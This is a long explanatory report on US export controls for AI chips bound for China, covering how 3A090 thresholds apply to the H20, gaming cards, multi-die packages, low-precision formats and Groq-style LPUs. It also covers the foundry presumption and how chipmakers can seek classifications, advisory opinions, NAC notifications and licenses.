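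A chip running a language model first processes the prompt (prefill) and then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). Prefill speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, and decoding speed mainly on how fast its memory is. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory that can transfer data at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the standard H100.

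A model with 40 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up 40 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, which fits on either an H20 or an H100. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read all 40 gigabytes from memory and do about 80 billion operations. The H20 takes 10 milliseconds to read the data and only about 0.3 to do the arithmetic. The H100 does the arithmetic in 0.04 milliseconds but takes 12 to read the data, so the H20 generates tokens about 19% faster.

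The result is very different for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. The chip can read each parameter once and use it for all the tokens, so the reading still takes about 10 milliseconds, but the arithmetic grows to 800 trillion operations, which take the H20 about 2.7 seconds and the H100 about 0.4. These ideal figures leave out the work of relating tokens to one another, but they show why one chip can be better at decoding and much worse at prefill.

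A chip that serves many users at once can also use each parameter several times per read, so arithmetic speed matters more. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, calculated that an H20 can do about 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and an H100 about 590. Arithmetic speed limits each chip only when the work requires more operations per byte than that chip's figure.

Liu estimated that a large DeepSeek model needs about 11 operations per byte when it decodes for 64 users, partly because the chips must also read each user's stored conversation. At that ratio, an H20 using 80% of its memory bandwidth would use only 12% of its arithmetic capacity, so most of the arithmetic capacity Nvidia removed would have been idle anyway. Liu calculated these utilization figures rather than measuring them, although Liu's tests of real H20s reached 81% of their rated memory bandwidth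 and 89% of their rated 8-bit arithmetic.

The H20 is not necessarily the best chip possible under such limits. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for designs that complied with the rules and ran language models well. Their optimized designs were 27% faster than a restricted chip at decoding and 4% faster at prefill.

The H20 became more controversial as companies used more computing power for inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that AI agents need inference almost continuously because they take many steps to complete a task, and that more inference would let a country run more automated AI researchers in parallel. This objection had little to do with the H20's TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the limits on AI chips leave out memory size and bandwidth, although both matter a great deal for AI.

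### Less or slower memory

Reducing memory bandwidth would have been a poor way to comply with 3A090, because it doesn't change a chip's total processing performance (TPP) or performance density. This is also why Nvidia could keep fast memory in the H20.

The H200 illustrates how much memory affects speed. IFP, a US think tank, explains that it uses the same logic die as the H100 but has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory instead of five, and the memory is of a more advanced type. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), this raised its memory to 141 gigabytes and its bandwidth to 4.8 terabytes per second to speed up decoding, without any change in arithmetic. The imaginary 40-billion-parameter model would write about 43% faster on an H200 than on an H100. Reducing bandwidth would slow decoding in the same proportion.

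In training, slower memory has less effect on large matrix multiplications, because the chip reuses each number many times. Reducing memory capacity can be a bigger problem because training software has to store intermediate results as well as the model. The customer may then have to spread the work over more chips.

Nvidia started to cut memory in 2025, after the April letter made memory bandwidth one of the grounds for requiring a license. The clearest example is a gaming card, the RTX 5090 D V2. It has 24 gigabytes of memory, down from 32 in the earlier RTX 5090 D, and 25% less bandwidth, but the same TPP.

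### Versions for gamers and workstations

A company can also rely on the exclusion for chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and aren't designed or marketed for data centers. Nvidia made slower versions of its top gaming cards for China because the originals were over that limit.

| Card | TPP | Memory | Status under 3A090 as a gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB, 1,008 GB/s | 3A090.a, but eligible for Notified Advanced Computing |
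| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 24 GB, 1,008 GB/s | Outside |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB, 1,792 GB/s | 3A090.a, but eligible for Notified Advanced Computing |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 32 GB, 1,792 GB/s | Outside |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 24 GB, 1,344 GB/s | Outside |

Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090 D in December 2023. It had 11% fewer active cores than the RTX 4090, and Nvidia said it was about 5% slower in demanding games. The company could have tried to sell the original under the license exception, but selling a slightly slower card avoided the risk that the government would refuse.

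Nvidia reduced the RTX 5090 D more selectively. It kept all the cores and memory of the RTX 5090 but cut the advertised AI performance by 29%, so a gamer would notice little difference.

These cards are weak at training mainly because they lack the fast links of a data center chip, so large groups of them work together poorly. They are quite good at running a model that fits in their memory, although even the RTX 5090 D has less than half the H20's memory bandwidth. Ning and Wentzlaff criticize the reliance on marketing to separate gaming chips from data center chips. They propose technical limits that would allow good gaming chips but make them inherently weak at AI.

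The RTX Pro 6000D shows why the distinction can be hard to draw. Nvidia based it on the RTX Pro 6000, a professional card it sells in workstation and server editions. Press reports in September 2025 described the Chinese version as a chip for AI inference and put its memory bandwidth at just under 1,400 gigabytes per second, compared with 1,792 for the standard workstation card. If Nvidia designed or marketed it for data centers, it would have to meet the density limits too. The reports mentioned no US license requirement, but they said that large Chinese companies showed little interest in the card and that China's internet regulator told them to stop testing and ordering it.

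### Limits in hardware and in firmware

A chipmaker can build a limit into the hardware, for example by using a smaller die, fitting fewer memory stacks or permanently disabling cores during manufacture. It can also set the limit in firmware, the built-in software that controls how a device runs. Firmware is cheaper to change and lets a company sell the same hardware in several markets. But a hardware limit is easier to defend to BIS, because the maker can show that the finished product lacks the capability.

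In 2022, BIS controlled chips that "have or are programmable to have" links of 600 gigabytes per second, so a chip that shipped with a slower setting was still covered if someone could program it to reach that speed. Nvidia closely followed this wording when it told Lee that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The statement didn't explain how the limit worked, and HotHardware could only guess that Nvidia had used some kind of lock.

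When BIS removed the link test from 3A090, it also removed the phrase about programming. BIS measures arithmetic performance by the highest rate "theoretically possible" with all the processing units running. A company could take this to mean the highest rate its firmware allows, while BIS could take it to mean the highest rate the silicon could reach. The RTX 5090 D, for example, has as many cores as the controlled RTX 5090, so if only a setting kept its AI performance down, its classification would depend on which reading was right.

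### Did Nvidia exploit loopholes?

Critics often describe all these products as ways around the rules. Fortune (2023) called the first versions for China a "clever tweak" to Nvidia's main chips and a new label. When BIS tightened the thresholds, it also spoke in its press release of the need to "close loopholes", and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised to shut off "pathways to evade our restrictions".

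In Nvidia's defense, it sold what the written rule allowed. CSET says the company "legally developed" chips below the thresholds. BIS wrote in 2023 that compliance programs "are designed to follow the rules as they are written", answering a commenter who thought good programs made further controls unnecessary. Companies can also tell from a numerical limit which products they may sell. If BIS had wanted to stop every chip close to the 4,800 limit, it could have set a lower one.

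Both sides are partly right, because "loophole" can mean a product that breaks no rule but defeats the rule's purpose. The A800 and H800 fit that description best. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced AI, and within a year it concluded that chips its test didn't cover were nearly as good for training as those it did. Nvidia had not violated the rule, but the test was flawed, and BIS responded by changing the rule.

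The description fits the RTX 4090 D badly. The 4090 D is a gaming card with a TPP of 4,707, the kind of product BIS decided to allow in 2023. BIS explained that it didn't want the new limits to cover more and more consumer chips as technology advanced.

The H20 is the most difficult case. BIS wrote the 2023 thresholds to control chips useful for training, and the H20 is much worse at training than the H100. Nvidia also designed it around limits BIS had just set with the A800 in mind. But Nvidia kept everything BIS didn't measure, including the fast memory that made the chip valuable for inference. Whether this defeated the rule's purpose depends on whether that purpose was to limit training or AI in general. By 2025 the government was more worried about inference than its thresholds reflected.

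Officials had given companies reasons for both confidence and caution. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, quotes Raimondo as saying in December 2023 that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips". Earlier that month, she had warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit and the new chip enabled China to do AI, she would control it the next day.

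## Chips whose classification is hard to settle

Nvidia could classify the H20 by doing simple arithmetic on datasheet figures, because the chip has one processor die and uses familiar number formats. 3A090 is harder to apply to other designs, because some packages hold several dies and some number formats have no obvious bit length. Classification can be harder still for the factory that makes a chip than for its designer, since the factory often has to rely on what the customer says the design can do.

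### Several dies in one package

Many AI chips now consist of several dies, often called chiplets, placed side by side or stacked in a single package. 3A090 covers "integrated circuits", but BIS doesn't specify in the entry whether that means each die or the whole package. Its other statements suggest the package. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), BIS told firms to count the area of each modern logic chiplet "within the package". BIS (2025) also worried that a customer could order modest dies from a factory and hire another company to package them into a product over the thresholds, which would only be a concern if the thresholds apply to the finished package.

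When a maker combines identical dies, the density stays the same but the TPP adds up. The packages below are imaginary data center products.

| Contents of the package | TPP | Counted area | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compute die | 1,500 | 500 mm² | 3.0 | Outside 3A090 |
| Two of these dies | 3,000 | 1,000 mm² | 3.0 | 3A090.b |
| Four of these dies | 6,000 | 2,000 mm² | 3.0 | 3A090.a |
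| A faster compute die and an input/output die with flat transistors | 1,900 | 500 mm² | 3.8 | 3A090.b |
| The same, but the 120 mm² input/output die has modern transistors | 1,900 | 620 mm² | 3.1 | Outside 3A090 |

The maker of the two-die product could stay outside 3A090 by putting each die in its own package, even on the same circuit board. BIS describes controlled boards as those containing integrated circuits "any of which" meets the limits, so it seems to test each circuit separately. The dies would then communicate more slowly, because signals travel faster within a package than between packages.

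The last two products do the same amount of computing and differ only in how the input/output die, which handles traffic in and out of the package, was made. The difference matters because BIS doesn't count the area of dies with flat transistors. Counting an input/output die's area at all assumes that it is a "logic die", a term BIS doesn't define in 3A090. It is one in the industry's usual sense, but a firm whose product's classification depends on those 120 square millimeters would be unwise to leave the question open.

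BIS counts the area of every level when logic dies are stacked. Suppose a package has a TPP of 2,300 and two stacked 400-square-millimeter logic dies. Using only the footprint as the area would give a performance density of 5.75, which falls under 3A090.b. Counting both levels gives 2.9, which is outside 3A090.b.

Memory complicates this. Static random-access memory (SRAM) is fast memory that designers usually build into the processor die, and when they do, BIS counts its area because it counts the whole die. BIS doesn't count high-bandwidth memory, because it regards it as memory and not logic. Neither answer quite covers a separate die that holds only SRAM and sits on top of the processor. If the upper die in the example were of this kind, the chip's classification would depend on whether BIS treated that die as part of the logic or as memory. HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth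 memory, raises a similar problem because some makers build its bottom layer in an advanced logic process. BIS's answer from 2023 appears to exclude that layer too, but it predates these products.

BIS offered to respond to concrete examples. According to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), the answers BIS has already published are informative but not binding, and a company that intends to rely on one should confirm it with BIS.

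### Low-precision number formats

Chipmakers keep adding hardware for shorter number formats as AI developers find ways to use them. On many chips, halving the bit length doubles the speed, so TPP stays the same. But a chipmaker can also speed up only one format. National Law Review estimates a TPP of 36,000 for Nvidia's B200 and 54,000 for the newer B300. The two chips are about equally fast at 8 bits. The whole increase comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic, which is of little use to customers who train models at 8 or 16 bits.

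A chip this far over the limit is controlled either way. The format matters more for a product close to a threshold, such as the RTX 5090 D, whose TPP of 4,750 is based on its 4-bit rate. In NVFP4, the 4-bit format Nvidia introduced with this generation of chips, each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which lets the format represent very large and very small values. The factor adds an average of half a bit to each number. Counting each number as 4.5 bits would raise the card's TPP to 5,344, well over the 4,800 threshold.

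The better reading is probably 4 bits, because BIS defines bit length by the inputs to the multiplication, and the hardware multiplies the 4-bit numbers before applying the scaling factors to the result. But applying a scaling factor is also a multiplication, and BIS wrote its definition in 2023, when few chips worked this way. The alternative reading adds 12.5% on a card where Nvidia left itself a margin of 1%.

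Some experimental chips avoid conventional multiplication. If a model's parameters can only be −1, 0 or 1, a chip can subtract, skip or add instead of multiplying. The result is the same as a multiply-accumulate, so a cautious maker would count each step as a multiply-accumulate and use the bit length of the value being added or subtracted. Analog chips, which multiply by combining electrical currents, are harder to classify. 3A090 covers chips with "digital processing units", which suggests that it doesn't cover a purely analog processor. But BIS also lists "in-memory processors" among its examples of covered chips, and many analog AI chips are in-memory processors with digital circuits around them.

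### Workstation cards in server racks

For a chip with a TPP below 4,800, the maker also has to decide whether it designed or marketed the product for data centers. The answer is usually clear for gaming cards but less so for professional workstation cards, because customers use them for engineering, film production and AI, and some companies keep their workstations in server rooms and let employees connect remotely.

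Nvidia's RTX 5880 Ada shows how much classification can matter. Nvidia introduced this workstation card in early 2024 with a TPP of about 4,430. It uses the same die design as the L20, the data center card Nvidia made for China, so its density is about 7.3. As a workstation product, it is outside 3A090. If Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centers, it would fall directly under 3A090.a, the strictest paragraph, rather than 3A090.b. Nvidia had to limit the L20 to a TPP of 1,912, so the marketing test let it offer more than twice the arithmetic performance from the same die design.

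One hint about the evidence BIS looks at is that a firm notifying it of a sale under the Notified Advanced Computing exception must include a datasheet or similar document, so that BIS can see whether the maker aimed the product at data centers or at consumers. A workstation card for professionals fits neither description well, but the maker doesn't have to show that its customers are consumers, because the exclusion covers everything "not designed or marketed" for data centers. Still, a brochure describing racks and remote users would greatly weaken the firm's position, even without the words "data center".

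### Inference chips with on-chip memory

The American company Groq designed the language processing unit (LPU), a processor for running language models. Most AI chips keep a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, while an LPU keeps them in SRAM on the die. SRAM is much faster but holds far less, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and presented its own version, the Groq 3 LPU, in March 2026.

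Groq's original chip and the Groq 3 LPU are specialized for inference, but both fall under 3A090.a, which BIS wrote with training in mind. The original chip, from 2020, could do 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 6,000. At 16 bits it could do only 188 trillion, for a TPP of about 3,000, but the higher figure counts. Nvidia rates the Groq 3 LPU at about 1,200 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That is a TPP of 9,600, twice the limit of 4,800, so no plausible dispute about die area or marketing could take it out of 3A090.a.

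Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, compared with 4 terabytes per second for the H20's memory. This bandwidth doesn't affect TPP, but the SRAM takes up space on the die, which lowers the chip's performance density. The large die needed to meet BIS's density test is mostly wasted silicon in an ordinary data center chip, but an LPU's designer can fill it with memory.

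In theory, a down-rated LPU could generate text for a single user almost as fast as the original and still fall outside 3A090. To generate a token for one user, a chip does about two operations for each byte of 8-bit parameters it reads. The Groq 3 LPU reads 150 terabytes per second, so it can use about 300 trillion operations per second for this task, a quarter of what it offers. A version limited to slightly less than 300 trillion would have a TPP just under 2,400, and with a die of at least 750 square millimeters it would be outside 3A090. It would be much slower than the original at reading prompts or serving many users at once. This rough calculation also assumes ideal speeds and ignores the links between chips, although a model of 40 billion parameters would need at least 80 chips.

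Press reports in March 2026 described a version of the Groq-based chip for the Chinese market, and similar reports followed in August. Nvidia denied them both times. It has confirmed the standard product and its specifications but no Chinese version, so nobody can calculate such a chip's TPP from confirmed specifications. The calculation above shows only that the thresholds leave room for such a chip, which is not evidence that Nvidia planned to build one. Two rounds of reports make it more likely that someone at least discussed the idea, but reporters may also have repeated the same mistaken rumor.

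If Nvidia wanted to sell LPUs in China, the government's letter of April 2025 might be a bigger problem than the thresholds. By Nvidia's account, the letter required a license for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. If "memory bandwidth" includes SRAM, even a heavily down-rated LPU would exceed the H20's figure many times over. If it means only external memory, the LPU has little or no bandwidth to measure, but its links could still be fast enough to require a license.

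The standard LPU, with a TPP of 9,600, appears to qualify on performance for case-by-case review of exports to China, although its on-chip memory is 23 times as fast as the bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. That limit applies only to DRAM, the type of memory used in high-bandwidth memory, and the LPU's on-chip memory is SRAM. BIS could still refuse the license.

### When the factory cannot see what a design does

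The designer of an unusual chip at least knows how it works. Most designers don't own factories, so they send their designs to a foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC and often hire another company to package and test the finished dies. These companies also need to know whether 3A090 covers the chips they export.

Until 2025, foundries relied largely on what customers told them and on BIS's list of warning signs, which included a product having more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the thresholds, so a dishonest customer could avoid suspicion by staying just below 50 billion. Checking the design itself was often impractical because contracts could forbid the foundry to analyze a customer's confidential files, and even with the files it is hard to work out how fast a chip will run.

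BIS wrote that the danger of false statements was "not hypothetical". In 2024, analysts found a die made by TSMC inside an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei, although US rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. According to press reports, the die came from an order by Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei.

In January 2025, BIS shifted the burden of proof with the foundry presumption, which covers any logic chip made in a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. That includes most modern phone, network and car processors as well as AI chips. A foundry or packaging company must treat such a chip as a 3A090.a data center chip unless it can rebut the presumption in one of three ways.

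| Who gives the attestation | What it has to state |
|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | The chip's TPP and performance density, showing that it is not in 3A090.a |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries | That the transistor count of the finished package is below the limit |
| An approved packaging company | The same |

Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted and listed. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Cerebras, but not Groq. Authorized designers haven't been vetted this way. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of two groups of friendly countries, have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips. The foundry reports this information to BIS every quarter and fills in a questionnaire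 about the customer, covering, for example, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or whether the buyer seems to be paying too much.

When a chip is outside 3A090.a only because of its market, the designer should attest that it neither designed nor marketed the chip for data centers, in addition to giving the chip's figures. Nvidia's figures for the RTX 5090 D, for example, would not rebut the presumption on their own, because a data center chip with the same figures is controlled. A successful rebuttal removes only the presumption about 3A090.a, so the chip may still fall under 3A090.b.

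For the other two routes, the limit is 30 billion transistors. BIS raises it to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 if the package has no high-bandwidth memory. Companies can estimate the count by multiplying the area of each modern logic die in the package by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, then adding up the results. With a process that fits 150 million per square millimeter, a single die of 190 square millimeters comes to 28.5 billion and passes, while one of 210 square millimeters comes to 31.5 billion and fails. Real designs are rarely packed that tightly, so a company whose chip fails can then use design software to make a closer estimate.

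The rule is poorly drafted in places. BIS set no separate limit for 2028, so a careful company would return to the limit of 30 billion transistors that year. One paragraph of the January 2025 text also reverses the test, requiring companies to presume the strictest classification for packages *below* 30 billion transistors. BIS's explanation refers to packages exceeding the limit, and the rest of the note makes sense only if BIS meant that.

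A transistor count is also an imperfect substitute for TPP. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a package under the 30 billion transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip, but Groq's original processor had about 26.8 billion transistors and a TPP of 6,000. A packaging company could have truthfully attested that the chip was under the limit even though it was in 3A090.a. The attestation wouldn't have changed that classification, and anyone who knew the TPP would still have needed whatever license the EAR required.

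### Later deadlines and fewer ways to rebut

BIS originally meant the easy route for authorized designers to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, these designers would have had to apply for approval, and they would have lost their authorized status 180 days after applying. A few days before that date, BIS postponed this requirement to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process applications. It expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers.

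A company that applies on the last day should remain authorized until late June 2027. It is less clear how long authorization lasts for a company that applied early. If the rule is read literally, the 180 days run from the application, so a designer that applied in May 2026 would lose its authorization before the deadline. BIS's own summary suggests a more generous reading, under which applicants "may be considered authorized IC designers for 180 days" after December 31. A designer that applied early should ask BIS to confirm which reading applies, because its foundry may refuse to ship without an answer.

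To get approval, an applicant must describe its owners, products and customers and agree to let US officials inspect its premises. A committee of several agencies then decides. Companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there, can't apply. A refusal doesn't create any new license requirement, and the company can apply again.

In November 2026, BIS closed both transistor-count routes to some designers. According to National Law Review (2026), the change covers designers that are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five countries BIS had just singled out for diversion risk. Foundries have to check both the designer's location and its parent's headquarters, since either is enough to disqualify the designer. According to National Law Review's earlier article, the purpose was to close off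 one way for Chinese companies to have their own designs made at foundries abroad.

BIS also increased the consequences of failing to rebut the presumption. While BIS wasn't enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide license requirement, a foundry that couldn't rebut the presumption had problems mainly with restricted destinations and buyers. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), foundries and packagers now need a license for a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorized.

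A hypothetical company in Singapore designs a car processor with 8 billion transistors. TSMC makes the die, and an approved company in Taiwan packages it. Until November, the packager could attest that the chip had far fewer than 30 billion transistors. It no longer can, and the designer can't be authorized because Singapore is in neither group of friendly countries. Unless BIS approves the designer, TSMC apparently has to treat the car chip as a data center AI chip and get a license to send it to the packager, even within Taiwan.

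### Should the factory carry the burden of proof?

BIS justifies the presumption by arguing that a designer that wants to divert chips to China has every reason to understate their performance, so its own statement is weak evidence. A foundry knows which process it used, and a packager knows which dies it put together. Very few foundries can make chips at the 3A090.a level, and BIS can supervise a handful of large companies much more easily than hundreds of small designers, some of which may be shell companies.

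BIS also argued that the burden would be modest, because designers in Taiwan and the friendly countries accounted for the "vast majority" of the foundries' revenue and could continue without a license. For the rest, it expected about 375 additional license applications a year. The November 2026 changes make that estimate outdated, because it dates from when a foundry could still clear a small chip from any country by its transistor count.

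The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US industry's revenue, asked BIS for exceptions and clearer instructions rather than asking it to drop the presumption. Its members have a commercial interest, but several of the problems it raised are real.

A foundry that relies on an approved packager needs the packager's attestation about the "final packaged" chip before it ships the dies. The packager hasn't made the package yet, so at best it can attest to a plan, and it may depend on the foundry for the technical details. BIS could easily fix this by accepting an attestation about the planned package and requiring a correction if the plan changes.

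The association also asked BIS to leave "dummy" transistors out of the transistor count, since they do no computing and only help the factory produce an even surface. BIS had told companies that use design software to count "both active and passive" transistors, which may well include dummies, so the association wasn't quite right to say that BIS had given no guidance on them. Leaving them out would make the count a better measure of computing power, but a dishonest designer could then misreport the number of dummies.

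Prototypes are another difficulty. Several customers often share a wafer to test their designs, and each gets a few hundred dies. The association wanted an exemption for these, or failing that, one limited to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers for each end user on a production run. The 600-die limit looks safe, because even if every die had a TPP of 4,800, the total would be 2.9 million, less than a quarter of the computing power at which BIS now restricts remote access for Chinese companies. Ten full wafers could hold many more dies, and a customer could order repeatedly, so BIS would have reason to set a yearly limit as well. An exemption seems hard to object to for chips that a foundry makes only to test its own process and gets back after packaging.

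The association's broadest request was to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. This would help the makers of ordinary commercial products most, but it could also exempt dies that are powerful when combined. At the ratio of performance to transistors in Groq's original chip, a 10-billion-transistor die would have a TPP of about 2,200, and three of them in one package would have well over 4,800. The association anticipated this and offered a narrower version that left out dies with high-bandwidth memory or fast connections to other dies. That version would have kept the protection against combining dies and still exempted the Singaporean car chip. Neither National Law Review nor Legal 500 mentions such an exemption in its account of the November 2026 rule.

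## What a chipmaker can ask the regulator before selling

The published rules don't clearly answer some of a chipmaker's questions, such as whether BIS counts a separate memory die toward a chip's area. The firm can put these questions to BIS in a formal request for a classification or an advisory opinion, or raise them at an informal meeting. If it has a particular sale in mind, it can notify BIS under the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) exception or apply for a license. But it can't get a binding assurance that it may export a chip before it builds or sells one (pre-clearance), because BIS prefers to stay free to react to new designs.

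### Classification requests

A chipmaker can ask BIS to classify a chip under section 748.3 of the EAR. The firm files the request online, recommends a classification and explains how the chip's figures support it. If it can't determine a classification, it has to identify the ambiguity that prevented it from doing so. It also has to attach brochures, specifications or papers with enough technical detail for BIS to classify the chip.

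The procedure doesn't require a manufactured chip, so a finished design with a fixed clock limit and die area should be enough. A concept whose TPP could fall anywhere between 2,000 and 2,600 probably isn't enough, because its classification could change within that range. A request can cover up to six items, so a firm could submit several versions of one design with different clock limits and see which ones BIS places outside 3A090.

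BIS normally answers without involving other departments. The Departments of State and Defense take part when a firm asks BIS to confirm that a component isn't "specially designed" for a controlled product, but the performance limits for AI chips don't depend on that term. The EAR give BIS 14 calendar days to answer a classification request, and a firm can't treat silence after that deadline as agreement.

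BIS's answer is its official view of the chip's classification, down to the paragraph, so it would distinguish 3A090.a from 3A090.b. Under section 748.3, however, nobody may cite it "as evidence that the U.S. Government has determined" that the chip is subject to the EAR. This restriction concerns only which agency has jurisdiction, so the classification is still useful. The State Department, for example, controls some radiation-hardened chips for military use, and BIS expects a firm to have ruled out State Department control before it asks. Jurisdiction is rarely in question for a commercial AI chip.

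A BIS classification covers only the chip described in the request, so it doesn't extend to a version with a higher clock speed or to a fast number format the firm left out. For a workstation card, BIS can consider how the firm has marketed the product so far, but not how it will market it later. A change to 3A090 also overrides an earlier classification. If Nvidia had obtained one for the A800 in 2022, it would have been out of date within about a year. BIS can also send a letter requiring a license for a chip outside 3A090, as it did for the H20.

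### Advisory opinions

An advisory opinion can cover any provision of the EAR. A firm might ask what "designed or marketed" means, or whether a particular sale needs a license and whether BIS is likely to grant one. It can send the request by mail, email or BIS's website. For a question of interpretation, section 748.3 lists only the firm's contact details and address, so a firm can ask before it has a design. For a question about a sale, the firm must also provide everything it knows about the buyer and the intended use, along with technical documents, the model number where appropriate and the classification if known. BIS has 30 calendar days to reply.

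A firm that provides only the minimum may not get a useful answer. On December 29, 2023, BIS published replies to questions about its new chip rules. One questioner asked whether a control on chip factories applied to a facility that made only prototypes and couldn't produce chips in series. BIS said it needed more information and encouraged the questioner to request an advisory opinion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls*. A chipmaker with an abstract question about memory dies could easily get the same response, so it would do better to send a drawing of the package and the calculation under each possible reading.

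An opinion from BIS that it is likely to grant a license doesn't bind it to do so. Its interpretations can also change. BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing, which WilmerHale calls "widely cited", stood for almost 18 years before the November 2026 rule narrowed it.

The advisory opinions BIS has issued to other companies are little help with AI chips. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* lists about 40 that the agency had published by May 2026, and none of the titles mentions 3A090. The newest dates from September 2023, a month before BIS introduced the present thresholds, and concerns the meaning of "gene" in another entry. The most relevant is a 2013 opinion on how the term "specially designed" applies to multipurpose dies and standard packages. BIS publishes only selected opinions, so it may well have answered questions about 3A090 privately, in which case only the firm that asked would know how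 BIS reads the entry.

### Notification under License Exception NAC

The NAC exception is for chips that do fall under 3A090. BIS's 2024 text, *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, covers everything in 3A090.b, and chips in 3A090.a if the maker didn't design or market them for data centers. A firm can use NAC to export to Macau and D:5 countries such as China, and to companies headquartered there. The companion exception, ACA, is for less restricted destinations and requires no notification.

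The firm files a notification at least 25 days before it ships, using the same online form as for a license. It has to give the chip's TPP and performance density along with a datasheet or similar document, so the product has to be nearly ready for sale. The firm can file before it has an order, because it can estimate future sales. But it must have a written purchase order before each shipment, except for commercial samples. One notification can cover repeated shipments of the same product to the same end user, up to the quantity and value the firm stated.

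According to BIS's *License exceptions*, each notification can name only one final recipient and one end user, and a distributor can't be a party to it. A firm that wants to supply ten Chinese companies therefore has to file ten notifications.

After 25 days, BIS's tracking system shows either a confirmation that the firm can use the exception or an instruction to apply for a license. The count pauses during a government shutdown, a catastrophic event or a long failure of the computer system. The autumn 2025 shutdown lasted 43 days.

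A chip can meet all the technical conditions and still need a license. BIS said in December 2023 that it would also consider the type of item, quantity, end user and end use, and would require a license application if a notification raised national security concerns. *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* (McClafferty and Mince, 2024) warned exporters not to expect routine approval.

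For the same reason, BIS turned down a suggestion to publish a list of eligible chips, which was meant to make the process less burdensome. A confirmation is also valid only for the exporter that filed, according to Export Compliance Daily. If Nvidia got one for a graphics card, a server builder selling the same card to the same customer would have to file its own. NAC therefore lets a company sell a particular quantity to a particular customer, and doesn't clear the product in general.

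In January 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to set up a formal interagency review of these notifications and an appeal for firms that BIS tells to apply for a license. The 2024 text includes neither. It also doesn't require BIS to explain a refusal, so a firm may not learn whether the problem was the chip, the customer or the size of the order. That is a good argument for requiring BIS to at least give reasons. The case for a separate appeal is weaker, since a firm can still apply for a license and several departments will then consider the sale. An appeal could also slow down the process, and its main advantage is that it takes only 25 days.

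NAC appears to remain in effect after the November 2026 rule. Holland & Knight name the license exceptions that BIS removed, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance, and NAC isn't among them. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the thresholds didn't change either, so the same chips presumably still qualify, though normally not for sales that fall under the new data center control.

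The current requirements for a notification's contents are less certain. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also required exporters to report the chip's memory bandwidth, the end user's NAC and license approvals over the previous 12 months, and whether the chips would be combined in a data center. BIS probably removed these additions when it rescinded the rule, but it kept some other parts, so an exporter should check the current text of section 740.8. Including the extra information anyway would take little effort.

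The same doubt affects ACA, with larger consequences. The Diffusion Rule extended ACA to every destination except Macau and the D:5 countries, and excluded companies headquartered in those places. If that extension survived, a firm could send an eligible gaming card to a Malaysian company without a license. Under the 2024 text it couldn't, because Malaysia isn't in either of the country groups that ACA covered.

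### License applications

Of these answers, only a license authorizes a sale that no exception covers. The application describes a specific transaction, including the product, quantity, value, buyer and intended use. For some chips sold to China, the applicant must also arrange independent testing.

BIS shares license applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under the EAR, BIS has nine days to initially process an application and refer it to the other departments, which then have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to higher-level officials, and the government has to resolve it or refer it to the President within 90 days. Some delays, such as waiting for the applicant to answer questions, don't count toward the 90 days. Press reports in August 2025 said that applications for all products took an average of 38 days in fiscal year 2023, but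 that the backlog had since become the longest in more than three decades.

A license usually lasts four years, covers only what BIS approved, and often comes with conditions. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice. A license is also a limited precedent, since the next buyer may look riskier to BIS.

The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in 2024 that companies couldn't tell which products BIS would license "except through rumors and by conducting market research". It proposed a public register of licenses by product category and key features, and faster decisions on comparable products from competitors once BIS had licensed one company's product. Customers rarely switch chips after designing one into a product, so a firm that gets its license six months late may have lost the sale permanently.

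A register would help firms decide whether an application was worth making. But US law protects the information in license applications, and in a market with two or three suppliers, even a general description could reveal who was selling what. A register could also mislead firms, because BIS may have approved a chip only for a particular customer.

### Informal meetings and AMD's MI309

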